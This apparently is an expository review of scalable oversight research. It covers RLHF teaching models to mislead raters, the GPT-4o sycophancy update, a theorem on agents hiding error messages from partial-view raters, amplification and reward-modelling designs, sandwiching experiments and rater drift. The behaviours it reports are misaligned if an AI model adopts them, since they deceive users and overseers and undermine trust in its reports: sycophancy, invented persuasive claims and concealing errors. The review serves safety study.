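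In Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, the reward model could compare an argument with the passage, so being right became a reliable way to score well. However, they reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with people. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, a less extreme fault that could still have encouraged denser code. The human judgements remain good evidence that these trained models fooled people more often, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size.

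In more recent experiments, described in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80% in simulated marketplace conversations. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead.

The effect was even larger in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), where the researchers rewarded small models only for changing a simulated listener's mind. Against a stubborn listener, one model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The reward didn't depend on truth, so this result represents the extreme case in which the judge can't or won't check anything.

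### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval can mislead people, and say it has already happened in commercial systems that learned from user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025.

The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the release. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

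The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Because the changes were made together, the thumbs data may have been only part of the cause.

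Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy either. It trusted the favourable results over the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The decision is understandable because, as the newsletter Interconnects pointed out, odd models are common during development, and it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong with one.

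This failure differed from the one in the reading experiment. Users may have been right about what they enjoyed, and anyone can recognise flattery when looking for it. But a thumbs-up measures how pleasant a reply is at that moment, while much of the harm from constant agreement comes later, so the reward left out that harm however many ratings were collected. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

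### Raters who see only part of the work

An agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the rater's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better under that belief. The paper proves that standard RLHF then produces the policy that looks best to the rater, which may differ from the one that is best.

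Lang and colleagues' theorem covers cases where the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and where the same events always look the same to the rater. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, it leads the rater to overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less.

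The proof is mostly subtraction. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks like 8 to the rater, and another is worth 7 but looks like 9. RLHF picks the second because it looks better. Apparent value minus true value is -2 for the first policy and +2 for the second. This difference can rise only if overestimation increases or underestimation shrinks. Any policy that looks better than the best one but is worse must therefore produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

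In one example, an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the agent can hide error messages. A trusting rater assumes that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, which teaches the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

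The theorem doesn't establish how often the policy that looks best is the wrong one, and it assumes unlimited ratings from a person whose choices follow a simple formula. But it doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive, or even that it is very capable. More capable agents are a concern here mainly because people give them longer tasks with more hidden steps.

Lang and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the training software accounts for what the rater could see. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour every time, while the corrected version learned the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about what they didn't see, which is difficult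 outside a toy example.

### Do fresh ratings, better raters and gentler training solve it?

The usual reply is that no serious developer trains an agent for ever against one unchanging rater. Developers can collect new ratings as the agent changes, hire experts, and stop training before it goes too far. The small model gives a rough idea of what some of these measures achieve. In the table, the attempts differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the second case above:

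| Situation | Winner's true quality | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100, rater error of 1 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
| Same, with half the rater error | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Same, averaging many raters who share half of the error variance | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| Best of 10, rater error of 1 | 0.34 | 1.38 |

A more discerning rater helps most. Averaging many ordinary raters removes their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. A smaller search reduces error and quality in the same proportion, so error still makes up four fifths of the winner's score.

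That last row is too pessimistic if the main danger is a rare trick. In the earlier example with the 10-point trick, keeping the best of 10 gave better results than keeping the best of 100. Limiting training helps most when the agent might discover something that fools the rater completely, which is why developers often penalise an agent for moving too far from its behaviour before RLHF.

Another kind of limit applies to what the agent learns from cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) address the problem that an automated judge may catch cheating early in training but miss it once the model has learned to avoid detection. They direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate part of the model, then remove that part after training. This can also prevent cheating that the judge never detected.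 They have shown this only with small models and simple automated judges, so it is unclear how well it would work with human raters and the subtler mistakes they miss.

Fresh ratings help against failures that anyone can see, like the endless Pong rallies, but they help less when the raters are fooled. In the reading experiment, raters gave fresh ratings of what the model wrote after training and still approved about two thirds of its wrong answers. More training on those ratings would have rewarded many of the arguments that had misled them.

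However, better raters were available for that task. Panels of three to five people supplied the correct answers after reading the same passages without a time limit. People could judge the questions well if they had time to read, so the three-minute limit was at fault. For work like this the reply succeeds, but careful readers cost much more than quick ones. The GPT-4o testers also noticed something that the user ratings had missed, but that helped nobody until OpenAI was willing to delay a launch because of it.

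The reply is weakest when no available expert can tell the difference, even with unlimited time. Better judges can still delay that point, and Christiano seems to agree. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks building better graders and fixing the ways models exploit them will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

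## The case for raising oversight in stages

Better judges delay the point at which nobody can tell an agent's good work from bad. Developers might keep delaying it by improving the judges every time they improve the agent, which is the idea behind staged, or curriculum-style, oversight. People supervise an agent on tasks they can judge unaided, use that agent to help them judge slightly harder tasks, train a better agent on those judgements, and repeat. The capability gap, the difference in ability between an agent and whoever judges it, could then stay small even when the agent is far more capable than any unaided person.

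Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Jan Leike at DeepMind each published a design of this kind in 2018. They had in mind tasks such as making economic policy or managing a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of such work to judge it, and its results may take years to appear.

### Splitting a question among copies of the model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, named their method iterated amplification. One round has four steps:

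1. A person takes a hard question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give that combined answer directly, without the person or the other copies.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it can handle those, the person can use copies of it to answer parts of slightly harder questions. The person and the copies together stay a little ahead of the model, which keeps learning to match them. If all goes well, the final model approximates the answers an enormous team of people would give.

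Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a transit system, and waiting to see which works better would take about ten years. The person evaluating the designs instead asks one copy of the model to compare costs, another to compare usefulness and a third to look for risks. The cost question splits into construction and maintenance, and then into finding similar projects and checking what they cost. Somebody still has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth. The researchers hope the model will learn such value judgements from how the person combines the answers.

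The method's main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy working alone. Even if ten copies together did only 10% better than one, the model would still have something to learn from them.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial puzzles. In one, 64 items are repeatedly shuffled in the same fixed way, and the model must work out where an item will be after, say, 20 shuffles. This question can be split into where the item is after 10 shuffles and where an item starting from that position goes in another 10. Repeated halving leaves single shuffles, which are easy to look up. The model learned these puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure for splitting questions, depending on the puzzle, while training on correct answers took tens of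 millions of examples.

However, a short program rather than a person split the tasks. The experiment shows that the training loop can work when someone knows how to divide the task, but as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test whether people can divide interesting real tasks. It also gave an early sign of how errors spread. At each level of splitting, the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's answers one level down, because each combined answer depended on getting several easier ones right.

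Iterated amplification closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, learns to predict what the search will find, and uses those predictions to search better. But it also learns from the result of each game. Iterated amplification has no such check, so if the person combines the answers badly, the model learns to do the same.

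### Training helpers to judge

The other design, recursive reward modelling, uses AI helpers to evaluate work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) start by training an agent with ordinary human ratings on a task people can judge. This agent then helps people rate a second agent on a harder task, perhaps by summarising long documents or checking one aspect of the work. The second agent's reward model learns from these assisted ratings. The second agent can then help people rate a third, and so on.

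One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would be very slow, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, although few could write a good novel. The design relies on Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. The researchers concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where an answer takes one word but checking it may take weeks. They would therefore also require an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

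The design also partly answers Wentworth's objection that finding one flaw is easier than ruling out all of them. In ordinary RLHF, the person's task resembles checking the statement ∃x φ(x), meaning that some plan x passes the person's test φ. With a helper, the statement becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that some plan x passes the test for every y. If y is an objection, one agent proposes a plan, another looks for the objection most likely to defeat it, and the person judges only whether that objection succeeds. Further helpers add further layers, such as replies to objections. The person no longer has to search for every flaw, but must trust that the helper would have found any serious one.

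### One report, three helpers

An agent might write a 300-page report, with 600 citations and hundreds of calculations, recommending that a coastal city build a flood barrier. If checking a citation takes ten minutes, checking all of them takes 100 hours, so a rater with one day will mostly judge how thorough the report looks.

In the first stage, people train a helper to decide whether each source supports the sentence that cites it. They can check its verdicts by reading the cited passages. Before they rely on the helper, they need evidence that it is reliable on work they can still check. A short trial is weaker evidence than it seems. A helper that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 60 random checks without a mistake (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), yet it would misjudge about 30 of the report's citations. People should therefore run longer trials and include false citations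 they have planted.

The second stage trains a helper to check calculations. The citation helper finds the table that each figure came from, and a person redoes a sample of the calculations to grade the new helper's verdicts. In the third stage, people train a helper to criticise the argument. It might point out that the report counts the barrier's benefits over 60 years but its costs over only 30. A person who would not have spotted this in 300 pages can confirm it in a few minutes, using the other two helpers to find and check the figures. The person then uses all three helpers to rate whole reports, and those ratings train the agent that writes the reports.

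This approach also requires splitting the evaluation into parts that together cover everything important. The report could have accurate citations, correct sums and a conclusion that follows from its evidence, yet leave out five studies that found such barriers ineffective. None of the three helpers looks for missing evidence. The writing agent can also learn that it won't be penalised for leaving out awkward studies. Leike and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest having one agent propose how to divide up an evaluation while another looks for what it has missed.

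Finally, mistakes must not accumulate. Suppose the citation helper accepts a study as evidence that barriers reduce flood damage by 40%, when the study was about a different kind of barrier. The calculation helper multiplies the 40% correctly, and the argument helper finds that the recommendation follows from the result. The rater now has three favourable verdicts on a false conclusion, and may trust it more than they would have without the helpers.

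### How errors build up

Suppose each stage has a 95% chance of preserving sound judgement, independently of the others, and that nobody repairs a failure. The chance that every stage succeeds is then about 86% for three stages and about 60% for ten. For a 95% chance that all ten succeed, each stage would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate in this way. They argue that if developers can limit the errors and reward modelling works, people could trust the whole series of agents by something like mathematical induction. The first agent is sound, and each sound agent helps to produce another, so all of them are sound. But induction works only if the step holds every time. If it holds 95% of the time, the probability that every agent is sound declines as described above. Sound early agents don't guarantee sound later ones either. evhub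 (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff.

Supporters of staged oversight can reply that developers can audit each stage, use separate checks, and go back to repair any failures they find. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of iterated amplification with one such check. Whenever training changes the model, a person inspects it with the model's help.

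The table shows roughly how much audits could help, assuming that an audit catches four out of five failures and developers repair all of those.

| Checks between stages | All sound after 3 stages | All sound after 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| One audit | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Two independent audits | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Two audits that miss the same failures | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| One audit that stops working after stage 5 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

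The reply is persuasive as long as auditors can recognise a failure. A person can always check the citation helper's work by opening the source, but may have no way to check a helper that criticises arguments nobody can follow. The last row of the table describes this situation, where audits work well at first but fail just as the agent becomes hardest to judge.

The checks also need to miss different mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggest that helpers might share parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, or even be copies of one agent. This would save work, but the helpers might then make the same mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. The 0.60 chance that all ten stages succeed assumes that each stage succeeds or fails independently. If one hidden cause decided the outcome of every stage, the chance would be 0.95, but the same cause might also keep the auditors from noticing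 a failure.

Developers must also act on what an audit finds, which OpenAI failed to do with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that certifying a system as safe at each stage never certifies that it will stay safe. Each certificate covers the system as it was, so the next change requires a new one. If the check comes after the change, the new system is already acting while people wait for the result. Adding AI supervisors doesn't solve this, because they need supervision too.

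This argument is a good reason not to treat staged oversight as proof of safety, but less of a reason to abandon it. The argument concerns general guarantees, and a check that offers no guarantee can still catch most failures. Developers can also reduce the danger from delayed checks by keeping a new system isolated until the checks are finished.

### Testing a method while experts can still mark the answers

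If people use staged oversight on work that nobody can judge, they may never learn whether the oversight succeeded. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test such methods earlier. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than one group of people but less than another. The less expert group tries to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the results.

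Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use medical advice as an example. People with no medical training would try to make a model give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers the model gives consistently. Once they think they have succeeded, doctors check the advice. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. The researchers eventually want a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to correct them once a model surpasses everyone.

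Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people chatted with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
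|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, even though the model was often wrong. They learned to trust it with facts but not with arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation each time to expose contradictions. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

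The participants' confidence was less reliable. When the researchers combined the answers into a vote that gave more weight to confident ones, results with the maximum confidence of 99% were correct 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. This overconfidence is a serious problem for staged oversight, because people must decide for themselves when a helper is good enough to begin the next stage.

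The experiment also made that decision easier than it would be in practice, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. It used answer keys in place of experts. The results cover only four people on each task, because the researchers excluded one from each group who had beaten the model without help. They also did not train a new model on the assisted answers, so the study tested only one stage. Evidence on whether several stages work in succession comes from other experiments, which test how well training carries over to harder tasks.

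Sandwiching also makes it hard to reproduce the capability gap that matters most. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discuss two common ways to create an artificial gap. Researchers can hide information from the judges, as the time limit in effect did, but this leaves the judges' ability to reason intact. They can also use a weaker AI system as the judge, but it may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Neither kind of test fully represents a future agent that might know more than people and also be better at reasoning and persuasion.

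### What the laboratories plan

Shah and colleagues' paper, Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of very capable AI, comes closest to adopting the 2018 designs. For sufficiently powerful systems, the company wants AI to help people judge instead of relying on human overseers alone, an approach it calls amplified oversight. In one of its examples, an agent writes a legal contract several thousand pages long and a second agent points to a flaw in a few lines, which a person can then assess.

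The plan describes iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, and a difficulty with each. Iterated amplification initially requires people to combine the partial answers themselves, while recursive reward modelling requires somebody to decide which simpler tasks the helpers should learn. The company has chosen to focus on debate between AI systems, mainly for its theoretical properties. Unlike the 2018 designs, debate doesn't require a long series of increasingly capable helpers.

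In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities won't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort, so the company can test its methods on each generation and prepare for the next few. Staged oversight needs much the same assumption, because helpers from one generation may be useless for judging the next if the gap is too wide. But the plan allows that progress without sudden jumps could still be very fast in calendar time once AI systems automate research. Developers would then have little time to audit each stage and might leave more of the auditing to AI systems, which would make independent checks harder to arrange.

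In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company would like this documentation to become a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. Requiring such evidence resembles an audit between stages, but it doesn't by itself make anyone better at judging the agent's work.

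OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, also describes a staged approach. The company isolates a model during research, tests its alignment and closely monitors it during internal use, and adds protections against misuse once outsiders have access. These stages determine who can use the model and under what safeguards, whereas in the 2018 designs each agent helps train the next.

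Both approaches face the problem of generalisation, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the fundamental challenge of alignment because smarter systems work in situations increasingly unlike their training (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Alignment and distrust*). Evidence from one stage may therefore reveal little about the next.

Developers also lack good grounds for choosing among the methods. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of AI agents, it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step scoring for agents in commercial use. Step-by-step scoring has the best results in mathematics, where people or programs can often check each step, but open-ended work often lacks such checks.

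Christiano now expects something looser than the design he published in 2018. According to Patel, the hope in the plan he describes is that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence while rapidly improving one another. Those systems might then design better stages than people could, but people would need a way to judge the designs before relying on them.

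## Do raters' standards rise as agents improve?

Ratings of this year's agent and last year's are comparable only if the raters have stayed the same. If raters judge the same work differently over time, which researchers call drift, a better agent can seem not to have improved and an unchanged one can seem to have got worse. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters became harder to please as chatbots improved, but their choices between two answers hardly changed in the months with the most data. Nobody has shown that these voters also became better at finding errors.

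### Praise that depends on past performance

Before language models dominated this research, people often trained agents by rewarding or punishing each action as it happened. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether such feedback depends only on the action. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. After each step, the worker moved a slider between punishment, such as scolding, and reward, such as treats, which the researchers coded from -50 to 50.

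The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. For the first two runs, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares. Others saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, or a good dog that took the best route. On the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. Its first step was an improvement for workers who had seen the bad dog, and they rewarded it with an average of +9.8. It was no improvement for the other workers, who punished it with an average of -18.3 if they had seen the alright dog and -10.8 if they had seen the good dog.

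MacGlashan and colleagues argued that feedback like this resembles the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the agent currently does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the expected total reward if it behaves as usual from the start.

Suppose trainers score an action by its value minus the agent's average. If an agent chooses equally often between actions worth 6 and 2, its average is 4, so the action worth 6 earns +2. If it later replaces the action worth 2 with one worth 8, its average rises to 7, and the action worth 6 earns -1. If it had instead settled on the action worth 6 every time, its average would be 6 and the feedback would be 0. This would explain why trainers give less praise once an agent has learned something, although they may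 also just get tired.

The fit isn't perfect, because the workers punished the alright dog for repeating its usual route, which has an advantage of zero. They also punished it slightly more than the good dog that had got worse, although that difference could easily be chance. They seem to have compared the dog's route with the best one as well as with its past routes. They knew the best route from the start, so the experiment shows that feedback can change while the rater's idea of good behaviour stays the same.

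### COACH and TAMER

These changes in feedback cause problems for a learning method that relies on a fixed score. TAMER, an earlier method, treats each rating as a measure of an action's worth in a given situation. It learns to predict these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses feedback to adjust the agent's behavior without predicting ratings. Positive feedback makes the agent's last action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the agent unchanged. The feedback replaces the advantage in a standard learning formula.

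The researchers showed the difference between TAMER and COACH with a small wheeled robot. It was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when the cylinder was alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. Under TAMER, the robot then drove forward. One reward was much less than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until it fell below the estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still again.

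The researchers constructed that case to expose TAMER's weakness. In a broader trial, COACH learned five robot behaviours in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching methods that suit COACH. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues later adapted COACH to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) and trained agents in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

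Arumugam and colleagues describe the 2017 Atari method as inspired by TAMER, but the Atari raters compared clips, which protects the method from rising standards. Suppose one action is worth 6 and another 5, and a rater judges both against the agent's current average. When the average is 4, the actions score +2 and +1. When the average rises to 7, they score -1 and -2. The better action leads by 1 both times, so the rater still chooses it.

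### Votes on chatbots that never changed

If this reasoning carries over to chatbots, people should judge single answers more harshly over time, while their choices between answers stay much the same. Chen and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, where voters can pick either answer, call a tie or say "both are bad". Voters learn the models' names only after voting.

They used only models that should not have changed, namely versions labeled with a date that companies promise not to alter and models with fixed, downloadable parameters. They excluded model names that could come to refer to a newer model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

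When raters compared the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all 14, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Across the whole site, voters were no more satisfied even though the answers had become much better. They rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), while a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

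Voters might have asked harder questions in 2024. The data don't include the questions' text, but accounting for their language, length and labelled features such as complexity hardly changed the result. For easy questions in English, the rise was still 1.30 points a month. A fixed model can also behave differently if its operator changes its standing instructions or limits its answers. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points. Chen and colleagues also accounted for changes to the website. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month and was statistically significant in all but one.

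The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half the votes were on pairs that people judged for about two months or less, so the long trend combines many short ones. Rejections also jumped in the final week, when traffic to the site surged. Without that week, the rise falls to 1.56 points a month.

### The same voters became harsher

The rise could still come from a change in who voted, if sceptics replaced the enthusiasts of 2023. To check this, Chen and colleagues followed voters over time and looked separately at people's first votes.

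| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 points |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The same voters became harsher, which a change in who was voting can't explain. Newcomers were also harsher than earlier newcomers, presumably because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Arena identifies voters imperfectly, by network address, which several people may share. The estimate for the same voter on the same pair is also based on only 11,642 votes.

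Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no more likely to reject the next pair of answers. This fits the idea that standards rise slowly with experience, but the data can't show that better AI caused the rise. The average quality of Arena's models rose at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the data just as well.

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. Any change in that share over the year's 7.4 months of data was at most 1.9 points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when there were fewer votes on a small set of early models, so it is clearly stable only from late 2023 onwards.

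The pattern fits a higher acceptance threshold, but the votes don't rule out closer scrutiny. If voters had become much better at finding errors, stronger models might have started winning more often, since they presumably make fewer errors. They didn't, which is slight evidence against closer scrutiny. However, Chen and colleagues used the same votes to decide which models were stronger, so a model could count as stronger despite making a kind of error that nearly all voters missed.

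The data also end in August 2024 and cover short conversations with chatbots that are now far out of date. They can't show whether standards kept rising at the same pace or how people judge agents that work for hours.

### Using unchanged models as a reference

Developers can measure much of this drift and subtract it. Chen and colleagues examined 18 unchanged models that had many votes and found that rejections rose significantly for 17 of them. A company that tracked only one of these 17 would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

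For each model, the researchers measured how rejections changed from month to month on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Suppose voters reject a model's pairs 18% of the time in January and 27% in June, while rejections of the reference pairs rise from 15% to 22%. Seven points of the nine-point increase are then drift that affects every model, which leaves two points for the developer to explain.

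The correction removes any change that affects all the pairs equally, so its success doesn't show what caused the drift. If everyone's questions had become harder, the correction would remove that effect too. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, in which raters judge the same saved answers to the same questions every month. They also suggest asking raters which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable.

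Raters meant something different by "acceptable" in 2024 than in 2023, so a developer who trains on labels from both years is mixing two standards. Adjusting all the labels to the older standard isn't always right, because if people now need more from a chatbot, current ratings should reflect that. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

### Scientists who disagreed with themselves

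A reference item can reveal a trend in raters' standards only if people judge it consistently enough. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-written ideas and one from a published paper in their field. The published idea was the same both times, but they weren't told it would return.

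The reliability of their overall scores was 0.59. A value of 1 would mean everyone gave the idea the same score twice, and a value near 0 would mean the first score barely helped predict the second. On the 10-point scale, one person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could confidently attribute the change to more than ordinary inconsistency.

The average score rose by 0.44 points, so if anything the scientists became more lenient, unlike Arena's voters. The rise was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval -0.12 to 1.01), though it became significant under some ways of excluding unusual responses. A separate group of 24 people rated seven ideas twice, and their average rose by only 0.13 points, also not significantly.

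The title therefore overstates the evidence. The study shows convincingly that individual scientists are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that scientists as a group became more lenient, nor does it rule out a shift. With this much inconsistency, a study of 63 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a true average shift of 0.8 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller shift.

Averaging many ratings largely cancels out random inconsistency but not a shift that all raters share. The scientists' priorities also seemed fairly stable, as Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

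Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to adjust an AI system that selected ideas, then had the scientists rate its new selection. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. To account for drift, the researchers subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the repeated idea, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points. They concluded that the improvement had disappeared.

However, the interval around that loss runs from -0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. The correction relied on one repeated idea per person, which added too much noise to tell whether the system improved. Arena's references worked better because they combined hundreds of thousands of votes. A developer with a few dozen raters would need to repeat many more items.

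### Criteria that form during grading

Some raters change their minds within an hour, before any new agent appears. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they used a tool for writing automatic checks. Most worked on a task where a model picked out names from 100 tweets. The participants wrote or approved a list of criteria and graded the model's answers as good or bad.

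The participants discovered some of their grading criteria only by grading answers. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several wanted to add a rule after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted a rule they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

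Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The participants hadn't set out to revise their criteria, and the criteria didn't consistently become stricter. Relaxing the rule about proper nouns might have been a sensible correction, or the participants might have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do.

One participant also gave bad grades to answers that did not seem bad, to match earlier grades. A rater who does this will look reliable in a test like the one at Duke, even if their standards have changed.

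Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) found criteria drift again in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a study of nutrition advice and mathematics teaching. Ten experts, ten ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria before and after seeing three answers. Experts contributed much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any answers. One dietitian, for instance, set limits on the added sugar in a recommended breakfast cereal.

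After seeing the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features of those answers, and their lists became more alike. Drawing criteria from the answers helps raters respond to behaviour they hadn't anticipated, but it may also narrow their attention to what the models produced. If every answer omits the same important warning, a rater working from the answers may never think to require it. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend involving experts both before and after anyone sees the answers.

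### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

Ratings can also change because the raters change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026, using a rubric that covered problems such as delays, interruptions and frozen video.

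The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a second regular reviewer had joined in May and scored roughly half of the recordings from then on. On the same batches of interviews, this reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer's. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this difference, the agent's score rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month.

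By the August 10 batch, the stricter reviewer was scoring 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%. This reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the others', which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. That offset most of the 0.48 rise in the agent's adjusted score since early May.

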